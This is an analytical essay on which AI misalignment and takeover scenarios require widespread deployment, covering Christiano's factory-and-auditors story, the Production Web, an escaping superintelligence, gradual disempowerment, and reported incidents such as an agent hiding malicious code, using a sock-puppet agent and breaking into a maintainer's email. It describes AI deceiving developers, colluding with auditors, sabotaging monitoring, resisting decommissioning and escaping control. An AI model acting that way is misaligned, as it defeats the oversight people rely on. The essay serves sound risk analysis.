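# Which AI misalignment scenarios depend on widespread deployment

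## What a misalignment scenario can assume about the spread of AI

Misalignment here means an AI system pursuing aims that its developer or user did not intend. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, including the conditions each step requires. Some threat models in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe work only if much of the economy runs on AI, while others require only one sufficiently capable system, which its developer may never have released.

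*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes an economy-wide scenario. Companies, police forces and legislatures hand more and more of their work to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as raising profit or reducing reported crime. People do get richer for a while. Then the measures stop reflecting what they were meant to represent. Police systems suppress complaints, and investors' AI advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world when it isn't. People notice and fix faults until the whole system becomes too complicated for them to fix, and by then human intentions no longer determine what it does.

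*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents a scenario with a single AI system. A company trains a model that becomes more intelligent than its makers. Training has given it aims nobody chose, and it lies about them to keep the company happy, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarises the argument. The model escapes from the company's computers, pursues its aims and overpowers anyone in its way. The scenario doesn't require any customer to have used the model. It is a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans against human opposition.

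A scenario is adoption-dependent if it fails when few people and institutions use AI, however capable the AI is. It is capability-triggered if it can happen once one system is capable enough, however few people use it. The difference matters most to people who are reassured by slow adoption. Astral Codex Ten describes what it regards as the reasonable case against alarm: AI may take some years to surpass humans, more years to diffuse (spread through the economy and its institutions), and more again to overcome the advantages humans start with, so the danger may be a century off. The reviewer replies that few honest estimates put the chance of the full nightmare within a decade below 5 to 10 per cent. Whether or not that is right, slow diffusion can postpone only the scenarios that require diffusion. Slow adoption by businesses and governments would delay the economy Christiano describes,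 but a model could still escape as soon as it was capable enough.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal obligations apply mainly once a company releases a system externally. That timing makes sense if a system can do harm only after it has customers. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a rule triggered by public release will probably come too late for an AI capable of takeover. It also warns against holding models back, because a wide gap between private and public models makes it harder for society to understand what is coming. A system with few users has few chances to produce a warning sign, meaning a visible, survivable failure that reveals misalignment before a catastrophe.

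### Misalignment, deployment and release

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes misaligned behaviour, which comes from a fault in a system's objectives, from failures of competence. If a system that trades shares tries to make money but misjudges a price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and a failure of competence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

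Christiano's economy fits this definition a little awkwardly, because a police department that trains a system to lower reported crime gets what it asked for. Reported crime is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a system can score well on it without delivering what they want. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) allows for such cases, since it describes misaligned systems as working as programmed while pursuing goals that conflict with what people wanted. It distinguishes misalignment from misuse, where humans use AI to do harm, and from dangers that emerge when many systems interact even though no single one behaves badly. It adds that most real risks will combine these categories in practice.

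Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where an AI system moves out of development and testing into a position of real-world influence, even if it has that influence only through people who follow its instructions. He grants that this is often gradual but treats it as a single moment for simplicity. The definition doesn't mention customers. An unreleased model that a company uses on its own software already influences the world, so internal use (an AI company's own use of a model, including one it has not released) can be deployment without release. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defines "internal deployment" as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it.

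Carlsmith also allows that a power-seeking system might gain real-world power without anyone deciding to deploy it, by breaking out of its training environment or finding some other channel to the outside. He calls this "unintentional deployment" and points to Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) for a finer breakdown. The *ARCHES* decision tree sorts cases by whether a single development team was mainly responsible, whether that team recognised how powerful the system was and that it was misaligned, and whether it permitted the deployment. The deployment is voluntary only if the team recognised both and still permitted it.

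Milder incidents similar to unintentional deployment have already occurred. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how several models, including an internal research model, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The company considers the impact of these cases minimal. Using access that someone left open by mistake is far less serious than the breakout Carlsmith has in mind, but these models still acted on the outside world during testing or internal use, without needing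 to be released.

### Four kinds of spread

"Widespread AI" can mean at least four things, and each can come without the others.

The most familiar kind of spread is user adoption, meaning how many people and organisations use AI and for how much of what they do. A system can have an enormous number of users and still control almost nothing. For example, a billion people could consult a chatbot about recipes and football while the engineers at the company that makes it do their own work without it, and no bank, ministry or army relies on it.

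An AI system can have a consequential role but few users. One of Carlsmith's examples is a system in charge of an electricity grid, which during certain storms sends power to one town and leaves another dark. Such a system might have a dozen users, all in a control room. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, list critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes settings, and expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI further into them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system need not outperform humans at everything to occupy such a role. It adds that this does not show that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe. Showing that would require a credible pathway to a permanent outcome.

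A scenario can also assume heavy internal use at AI companies. A developer could run thousands of copies of an unreleased model on its own code and experiments while nobody outside knew the model existed. This overlaps with consequential use, since AI research is one of the high-stakes settings, but it deserves its own heading because outsiders see so little of it, and surveys of how many firms have bought AI tools would not measure it. In early 2026 the evaluation group METR got unusual access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, though METR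 expected that to change substantially within months.

Finally, proliferation among developers is growth in the number of actors able to build highly capable AI, or to run and modify it freely. The easiest route is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. If two hundred research groups each downloaded one and altered it for their own experiments, while hardly anyone else used AI, there would be many developers and few users. The danger would come from repetition. Carlsmith observes that small risks accumulate over time and across many actors, even when no individual decision adds much.

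### Testing what a scenario needs

We can find out which kind of spread a scenario needs by holding AI capability fixed, reducing one kind of spread to near zero, and checking which step of the scenario fails.

Christiano's economy scenario requires AI to hold consequential roles, since a system that nobody has put in charge of policing cannot corrupt the crime figures. It does not require many developers, because one company could supply every police force and legislature with the same model. The escape scenario requires neither users nor rival developers. Whether it requires much internal use is less clear. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that agents in internal use could sabotage AI research, copy their own parameters off company hardware and recruit human supporters, and says such risks could arise even during training. If that is right, an escape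 requires a capable model and a way out, and heavy internal use mainly creates more opportunities.

Holding capability fixed is artificial, because customers' money pays for the next training run and a collapse in user adoption would probably slow capability growth as well. But that slowdown would affect how soon a scenario could begin, and counting it would make every scenario look as if it depends on adoption.

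A scenario that assumes widespread deployment may still be possible without it. Christiano says that his story "envisions reasonably broad deployment of AI", which becomes less likely the faster AI improves, and that with fast enough progress he would expect the same basic problems to occur inside an AI lab. Systems could still seek influence there by appearing helpful to whoever grades them. But the corrupted crime figures and flattered investors in his story depend on AI being used outside the lab. A scenario that remains possible without widespread deployment may therefore no longer be the same scenario.

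The division between adoption-dependent and capability-triggered scenarios is also different from the better-known division between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a decisive catastrophe as one abrupt event, and an accumulative one as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse. An abrupt catastrophe can still require years of adoption. In the second half of Christiano's post, automated systems fail together in a rapid cascade, which is possible only because society has come to depend on them.

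### What deployment contributes

Deployment can do three jobs in a scenario, and a scenario may need it for one and not for the others.

Widespread deployment can create the misaligned aim. If a company trains a model on its users' approval, the users help shape the model's aims, and this fault cannot arise without them. Clarke, in a short summary of Christiano's post, gives maximising positive feedback from an operator as an example of an easily measured goal. Deployment plays a different role in the case Carlsmith describes, where systems behave well on everything they meet in testing but seek power when they encounter a certain input in use. There, it triggers a disposition that training had already put in place. Yudkowsky and Soares also locate the fault in training. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who use contraception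 and join monasteries.

Deployment can also give an AI the power to act. Its starting position is the money, machines, access and trust it already holds when it begins to act against human interests. Stix and colleagues analyse much of this in terms of affordances, the means a system has of affecting the world, and permissions, what its operators authorise it to do with them. They worry about a future in which AI systems either have enough of these to cause a loss of control or could acquire them independently. Most of the disagreement about adoption is over which of these two routes a scenario takes. In Christiano's economy, people hand over the power in the ordinary course of business, whereas the escaped model has to take it. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios*, begins somewhere between the two, with human-level AI already at work across society when a lab trains a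 much stronger system. Whether such a scenario needs the earlier systems or merely has them in the background depends on what the stronger system must get from them.

Deployment can also make the result irreversible. Christiano, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, people have no other way of getting the work done, and the collective system is powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to roll the change back. An economy that did not depend on AI would still have other ways to get the work done. Yudkowsky and Soares put the point of no return much earlier, and in their story it does not depend on whether anyone relies on the AI. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, places it at the moment when the fictional company Galvanic presses on despite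 the warning signs, because once a superhuman AI with alien preferences has escaped, it is too late.

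## AI systems that pursue poor measures of success across the economy

Christiano's *What failure looks like* opens by comparing two tasks. A system trying to get a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice can test different kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't be done by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

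The institutions in his scenario deploy AI because it improves the measures they use to judge success. These proxy objectives include profit, reported crime, investors' wealth on paper, and how well legislators seem to be solving problems.

At first, companies manipulate customers and capture regulators, as some already do, and educated people disagree in good faith about whether AI systems are any worse than corporate lobbyists or corrupt officials. Some governments slow down, but quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People lose control gradually, as it becomes impossible to repair the system without more AI, and as millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals work against any large reform.

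### The factory and its auditors

In April 2021 Christiano published a more detailed story with a better proxy objective. Developers train AI systems to produce results that look good to people, even to people who have had time and AI help to look for fraud. Manufacturers, investment funds and defence contractors use these systems, and eventually regulators do too. Investors fear missing a boom, and the American defence establishment fears that falling even a few years behind China would make the United States irrelevant.

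One of the story's examples is a factory whose AI manager colludes with its auditors. At first, the factory's products sell and its owners can follow what the robots are doing. As the designs get harder to understand, the owners switch from judging the plans to judging the results, and they rely on the auditors to value the output. Then the factory and the auditors together produce an excellent quarterly report that doesn't correspond to any revenue.

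The company can fix this easily enough by training the system on the corrected figures whenever somebody corrects an audit, and adding a large penalty. It also audits the auditors, puts cameras in their offices and records their email, so that it would have evidence of a threat or a bribe. The system learns that a good report this quarter counts for little if anything looks suspicious next year.

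A hypothetical example shows why this works and how it can fail. Suppose that in training the system earns 10 points for honest production, while a faked report earns 15 if undetected and loses 100 if detected. If the chance of detection is *p*, faking earns 15(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, which is more than 10 only when *p* is below about 4 per cent. Auditors who catch one fake in ten are therefore enough to make honesty score better. Making the penalty ten times larger would lower the threshold to about half a per cent. But if a fake is practically undetectable, even an enormous penalty makes little difference, because the system almost never incurs it.

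In Christiano's story, the chance of discovery falls because people stop understanding what they are inspecting. By then, most factories make parts for other automated factories, and inspectors who take one apart find robots and components they don't understand. They can ask AI auditors, but ordinary auditors report no problem, and those trained to be sceptical always report a problem they can't demonstrate. Nobody can tell whether the factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI system.

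By this time, machines have also built most of the cameras and communication links. Humans lose control when the machines corrupt or destroy this equipment and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. No report shows the sabotage, and the factory's figures look perfect throughout.

A reader of the story asked why no inspector AI would expose the plot to earn a reward. Christiano answered that if the plot were comprehensible, people would already have trained systems to explain it to them. The story therefore depends on plans that don't look clearly bad to humans even after someone has pointed out every catch. He considered this one of the ways the story is more pessimistic than what he expects. He also thought people would probably have more time to solve the problem and would make much more progress on it.

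### Competition between automated companies

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) puts more weight on competition. In its Production Web scenario, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't automate start to fall behind, so they automate too, and soon the mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities can supply each other without outside help.

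The proxy objective is roughly to maximise production in each firm's own sector. Critch adds that the systems' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned to whatever made a business productive when the software was new.

Auditors lose oversight first, because human-run banks are too slow for the automated firms, which switch to digital currencies that leave no useful paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, and since competition law mainly protects consumers' welfare, nobody can make a legal case that the firms do harm. Even their own board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and supply basic needs, so nobody can stop them. Humans die out as the machines use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

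Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, firms automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. Competitive pressure drives each step regardless of who takes it, and Critch calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough to stop it.

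Christiano raised a good objection in the discussion of Critch's post. A firm whose AI was aligned would also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently, so it is unclear at what point it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition explains why firms hand over decisions so quickly and why nobody dares to stop, but it doesn't obviously explain why production turns against the owners. The scenario seems to need misaligned objectives as well to explain that, unless people can lose their influence without any misaligned system, which is a separate argument.

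### Systems that fail together after a shock

The second half of Christiano's 2019 post describes AI systems that want influence, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Such a system has a reason to do well in training, because systems that perform well get used. If developers favour systems that seem nice and straightforward, it also has a reason to seem that way. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, and might give it roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to fake them.

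Once deployed, these systems make money for their owners and give reasonable advice. Occasionally one fails visibly. For example, an automated company steals the money it handles, or a police system starts seizing resources and resists being decommissioned. People know there is a danger but can't tell how big it is. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

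Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack occurs. While people could still recover from a general breakdown, each system does better by behaving. A large enough shock creates the first moment when people couldn't recover, which changes the incentives of many systems at once, even if they haven't conspired. A few stop doing their jobs. The disruption pushes others into conditions unlike anything in their training, so they fail too, and frightened people make it worse. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one leaves powerful influence-seeking systems in place afterwards.

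This scenario requires widespread adoption because failures can spread only through AI systems that are already in use, and because people could recover if they had another way to do what those systems do. Christiano also describes a version without any visible catastrophe, where military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. That version could happen in a country that had automated its military but barely changed its shops and offices.

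### If few firms delegate decisions

Suppose AI is as capable as in these stories, but only a handful of firms let it make decisions. An automated factory still has the faulty objective and can still learn to deceive its auditors, but the fraud is much easier to catch. The auditors can compare the factory with others that people understand, its customers and suppliers keep their own records, and its account at a bank run by humans shows that revenue is missing. If those checks fail, the owners can close the factory and buy their widgets elsewhere.

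Without widespread deployment, the scenario therefore fails at the step where people lose the ability to correct the system, and the other scenarios fail at about the same step. A few automated companies can't form a self-sufficient Production Web, because they still depend on human-run firms for materials and electricity. A shock might disable several automated systems at once, but people would still be running enough of the economy to replace them.

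The share of firms using AI is probably a poor guide to how close an economy is to this point. It matters more whether AI does the checking as well as the work, and whether people could still manage without it. A country where only one organization in twenty delegates decisions to AI, but these include the main auditors, the banking regulator and the companies that run the electricity grid, could be in more danger than a country where half of all restaurants let AI set the menu. These scenarios need AI in consequential roles, and widespread use matters mainly because it tends to put AI in such roles.

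In the fastest version of Critch's scenario, a company releases software for building programs that negotiate deals and keep a cut of the profits. Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Hardly anyone had delegated anything to these programs at the start, but they found their own business partners. If AI were that capable, low adoption in one year would be weak evidence about adoption in the next. The programs still need people's agreement, since mining and construction companies build their first facilities, so widespread refusal would prevent this scenario, though ordinary slowness in adopting AI might not.

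### Evidence from today's AI agents

Christiano and Critch wrote these scenarios before AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were in common use. The behaviour of real agents now gives some evidence about individual parts of these scenarios.

The factory satisfies its assessors at the expense of the people the assessment was meant to protect. In a lecture in November 2026, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

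That gives some support to the first step in his stories, though a system can adapt to its evaluator without caring about the evaluator's approval for its own sake. The behaviour appears in testing, so this step doesn't depend on adoption, even if the economic collapse does.

A case he described the same week is closer to the factory's collusion. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that a Claude agent working on a challenge in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. When human maintainers got in the way, the agent hid what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as a user of the product, to persuade a maintainer that the request was reasonable, and it broke into the maintainer's email. The agent was trying to get past a human check by manipulating the person responsible for it. People found out,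 whereas in the factory story every check eventually fails this way.

A single incident, or a small simulation with a few agents, can show that a mechanism exists but not how strong it would be in an economy. Real firms can sue, change suppliers or go bankrupt, and people can pass new laws, all of which might stop a problem that runs unchecked in a simulation. On the other hand, real firms have rivals that profit by skipping the checks. Finding a remedy that works in a simulation would also be weak evidence that the problem can be controlled, because many remedies work in Christiano's factory story too. The trouble in that story starts when people can no longer tell whether a remedy is working, and a short experiment whose results humans can still check doesn't reach that stage.

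### Would firms keep using systems that fail them?

Many people will doubt that firms would keep using AI that cheats them. A company that loses money on a bad system has good reason to drop it, and a company that keeps such a system will lose business to competitors that don't. Companies don't need to understand how the system works, as long as they notice that they are losing money.

Christiano accepts much of this in his 2021 story. In one early failure, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. Regulators close the fund, developers train later advisers to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as fraud, and soon nobody uses such sloppy systems. He replies that the surviving systems look successful by every measure the firms have. Firms can drop a system only for failures they detect, so after years of dropping bad systems, those that remain either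 work or fail in ways the firms don't detect. Most of the survivors will be honest if honest work is the easiest way to look good, but the same market pressure will favour deception if deception becomes easier.

The reply is more convincing when the organization using the AI doesn't see the failure or isn't harmed by it. A police force may never learn about the complaints its system suppressed, and a company has little reason to drop software that makes money by misleading its customers. The reply is less convincing when people can check the result themselves. A landlord knows whether the heating works, and a shareholder can try to spend the dividend. A fraud could survive such checks only if AI controlled a long chain of records and institutions, which would again require deep adoption.

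The risk also depends on how fast the transition happens. Christiano guessed that the change from a slightly weird world to one completely transformed by AI might take 3 to 30 years, and he set his story near the fast end. He thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. Slow adoption would help in the same way, but only if people used the time to build checks that don't rely on the systems they are checking.

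### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano's view of the danger has since changed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he has long believed AI would take off relatively gradually, but by September 2026 saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

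A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current course. Christiano had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These numbers are one well-informed person's judgement, and he didn't derive them from a model of the economy.

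The near-term route that Christiano now has in mind hardly involves the economy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI development. AI does more and more of the research, which produces better AI, which does the research faster. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises how a swarm of agents inside an AI company could then gain effective control of the company and copy itself out. Billions of copies could take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government.

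This scenario needs heavy internal use of AI at one company, but it doesn't need police forces, factories or banks to have delegated anything to AI. It also needs computers worth taking over, which have existed for decades. Patel says in the introduction to the interview that humans might be unable to compete with or control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. In another Toronto lecture, which Gibbs also reports, Christiano added that an AI resisting a government could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the culprit was AI, the government or the technology companies. The AI would need human contacts for this, but it could make them after it had begun to act.

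He still explains the source of the bad aims in the same way. Field reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, warn that training rewards models for high scores and doesn't teach them to really help people. His account of how the systems get their power has changed. In the 2019 version, people gave it to them gradually because the measured results looked good, though he wrote even then that with fast enough progress the same problems would occur inside a lab. He now thinks progress may be that fast. Much of the risk he describes lies beyond the next year, so the slower scenarios may still have time to happen. But Constantin reports that he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. This is his most urgent proposal, and it isn't about how widely people use AI.

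## Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence as AI replaces their work

In Critch's Production Web, competition explains why firms hand their decisions to AI, but not why automated firms would stop serving their owners. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain that kind of drift without assuming that any AI system misbehaves. They set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and presented a shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year. It consists of six claims:

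1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
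4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. Money buys political influence, for example, and political influence makes money.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

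Most of the argument depends on the second claim. A government that wants its army to fire on protesters needs soldiers willing to do it. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them. These dependencies act as safeguards, although nobody designed them to, and they are easy to overlook because every society has had them. A company that replaces staff with AI may only want to save money, but it then has one less reason to care what people want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the overall loss as an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational for whoever makes them.

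Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the gradual disempowerment argument but thinks it makes a great point about culture. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), he notes that cultures have so far had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive. An ideology that told its followers to stop working or eating would soon have no followers able to spread it. That limit no longer applies once AI does the productive work.

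### From tax revenue to representation

A state that gets most of its money by taxing wages and workers' spending has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, and it loses revenue during a general strike. If AI takes over most jobs, wages shrink and the profits of companies that own AI grow, so the state turns to taxing those profits. Its finance minister then worries less about unemployment and more about AI companies moving their data centres abroad, and spending on schools and hospitals no longer brings in revenue. Elections may continue, but the government has less to lose by disappointing voters, especially if AI has also replaced the clerks, police officers and soldiers who might have refused its orders.

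*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this loss of influence to what happens in rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of their citizens' labour. It says most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments spend oil money on public jobs and subsidies. But the Gulf states may illustrate the lack of political influence better than poor countries would, since their citizens have little say in government even though they are fairly comfortable.

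The comparison has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so earlier institutions seem to matter a great deal. The Gulf states also depend heavily on migrant workers, who have even less influence than citizens. Their position, like the history of slavery, shows that being needed doesn't give people power if they can't safely withhold their work. The second claim is therefore too simple, but it is more plausible for societies where workers can already strike, resign and vote, because those workers have influence to lose.

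The proposed remedy is a token tax, a tax on the units of text that AI models process. Governments would pass it before they lose the incentive to. On its own, though, the tax would make the state more dependent on AI revenue. It would help citizens only if the law also committed the money to them in a way that later governments couldn't easily undo.

### When one system blocks repair in another

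People who lose their wages would normally vote for a party that promised to redistribute the profits. But in the chain above, the government already depends on the companies it would have to tax more heavily, and those companies can pay for lobbying. If voting fails, organising could also be harder, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour at about the same time. Boycotts would also achieve less, because people without wages have little spending to withdraw.

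*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts with culture. People form their values through culture, and they use those values to govern the state and the economy. A culture that favours handing things to AI produces politicians who favour it too, and they loosen regulation, which leads to more AI. The paper cites social media as evidence that recommendation algorithms can already radicalise politics and shift elections, but how much the algorithms contributed to either is still disputed.

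In the discussion of his post, Davidson asked why the three systems, if they start out serving people, wouldn't reinforce one another in staying that way. For example, voters could tax AI companies, and people with money could pay for media they trust. The links between the systems amplify a change in either direction, so something else has to push them away from serving people. In this theory, competition does this, because a firm or state that keeps people in roles AI does better will fall behind.

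### Institutions can fail people when every AI obeys

Each AI system in this scenario could do exactly what its operator asks. The tax office's system finds revenue, the broadcaster's keeps viewers watching, and the welfare ministry's reduces the cost of handling claims. But the institutions become misaligned and stop producing what people want from them. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and former team lead at Anthropic, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025) that aligning AI systems with their operators would not prevent this. He estimated a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

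Davidson is far less worried. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in charge. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but some will still own the companies and machines. If AI systems own nothing, all the income from their work goes to human owners. Even if AI systems were paid, companies could create so many copies that pay would fall to roughly the cost of running them, and governments could tax more than half of anything above that. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

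Kulveit replied that owning something on paper may not mean controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. He also expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than its nominal head. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Another reader pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed as British kings lost their power. The analogy therefore supports a violent struggle at least as well as a slow drift that nobody notices.

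Davidson's argument is the stronger one for people at the very top, who would have the means and the motive to protect themselves. But it gives little reassurance to most people, who own few assets. He says himself that the mechanism is much more convincing if it disempowers most people and leaves the owners of capital in control. In that case, gradual disempowerment would lead to oligarchy without a coup.

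Davidson also tried to construct the strongest case for everyone losing power. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete to sell systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Giving these systems more freedom is profitable, so people come to believe that it is right, and they choose AI advisers that don't warn them about it. The sensible minority controls less of the economy every year. Davidson doubts that this slight misalignment would last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it. Those systems would either succeed or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is a takeover scenario.

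### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI. If the economy grows tenfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth, they are twice as rich as before but no longer control four fifths of what gets built, researched and decided. Many people might not mind this. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need. For example, more productive automated businesses might outbid them for land and energy, with no state willing to step in. Even if something feeds and houses them, they may have no more say in their future than cattle on an industrial farm, a comparison that Kulveit and colleagues make.

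Growth makes up for a smaller share only while it produces the things people need. A tenfold increase in computing power, for example, doesn't create more farmland. Showing that relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment therefore requires a separate argument about scarce resources and who enforces people's claims to them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A low score, even one that lasts for decades, is existential only if people have also permanently lost every realistic way to recover their influence. The scale doesn't specify whose influence counts, so a world with a few powerful owners and billions of powerless people could get almost any score.

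### Replacement matters more than the number of users

Gradual disempowerment depends on adoption more than any other scenario considered so far. If AI could do every job but employers, ministries and armies kept their human staff, the state would still need people's taxes and cooperation, and the argument would fail at its third claim. AI gains influence in this scenario only because institutions choose it over people, whereas an escaped model can take over computers that nobody meant to give it. Like Christiano's economy, the scenario requires AI in a great many roles, but a few developers could supply it.

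Casual use of AI doesn't cause gradual disempowerment, because people keep as much bargaining power at work as before. A nurse who uses AI to write up her notes still has influence because the hospital can't run without her. Culture is a partial exception, since people who spend their evenings with AI companions and AI-made videos are already replacing human friends and film-makers. But if only culture changed, the state would still need human workers.

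The tax chain might also begin in a country that uses very little AI. A small state that hosted data centres for the rest of the world could come to rely on that income, as oil exporters rely on oil. Its citizens would keep some influence because they would still do most of the work at home, but the government would no longer depend on them for revenue.

People can lose influence over their work before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. If these teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly approve what the AI suggests, important work could drift away from human values while employment stays high. AI would then have replaced human judgement, but job-loss figures would not show it.

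### Many smaller harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe also builds slowly, but it ends in collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household appliances. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

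In Kulveit's account, by contrast, the factories and ministries may run very well without the public. The two accounts also depend on adoption differently. Cyberattacks and propaganda are misuse, and a few skilled people could carry them out even if hardly anyone else used AI. The job losses, connected appliances and automated trading require wide deployment, and they make Kasirzadeh's society too fragile to recover. With little adoption, the attack on the power grids would still be a disaster, but more of the economy could keep running.

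She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but most societies recovered from it, so it is weaker evidence that they can't recover from such shocks.

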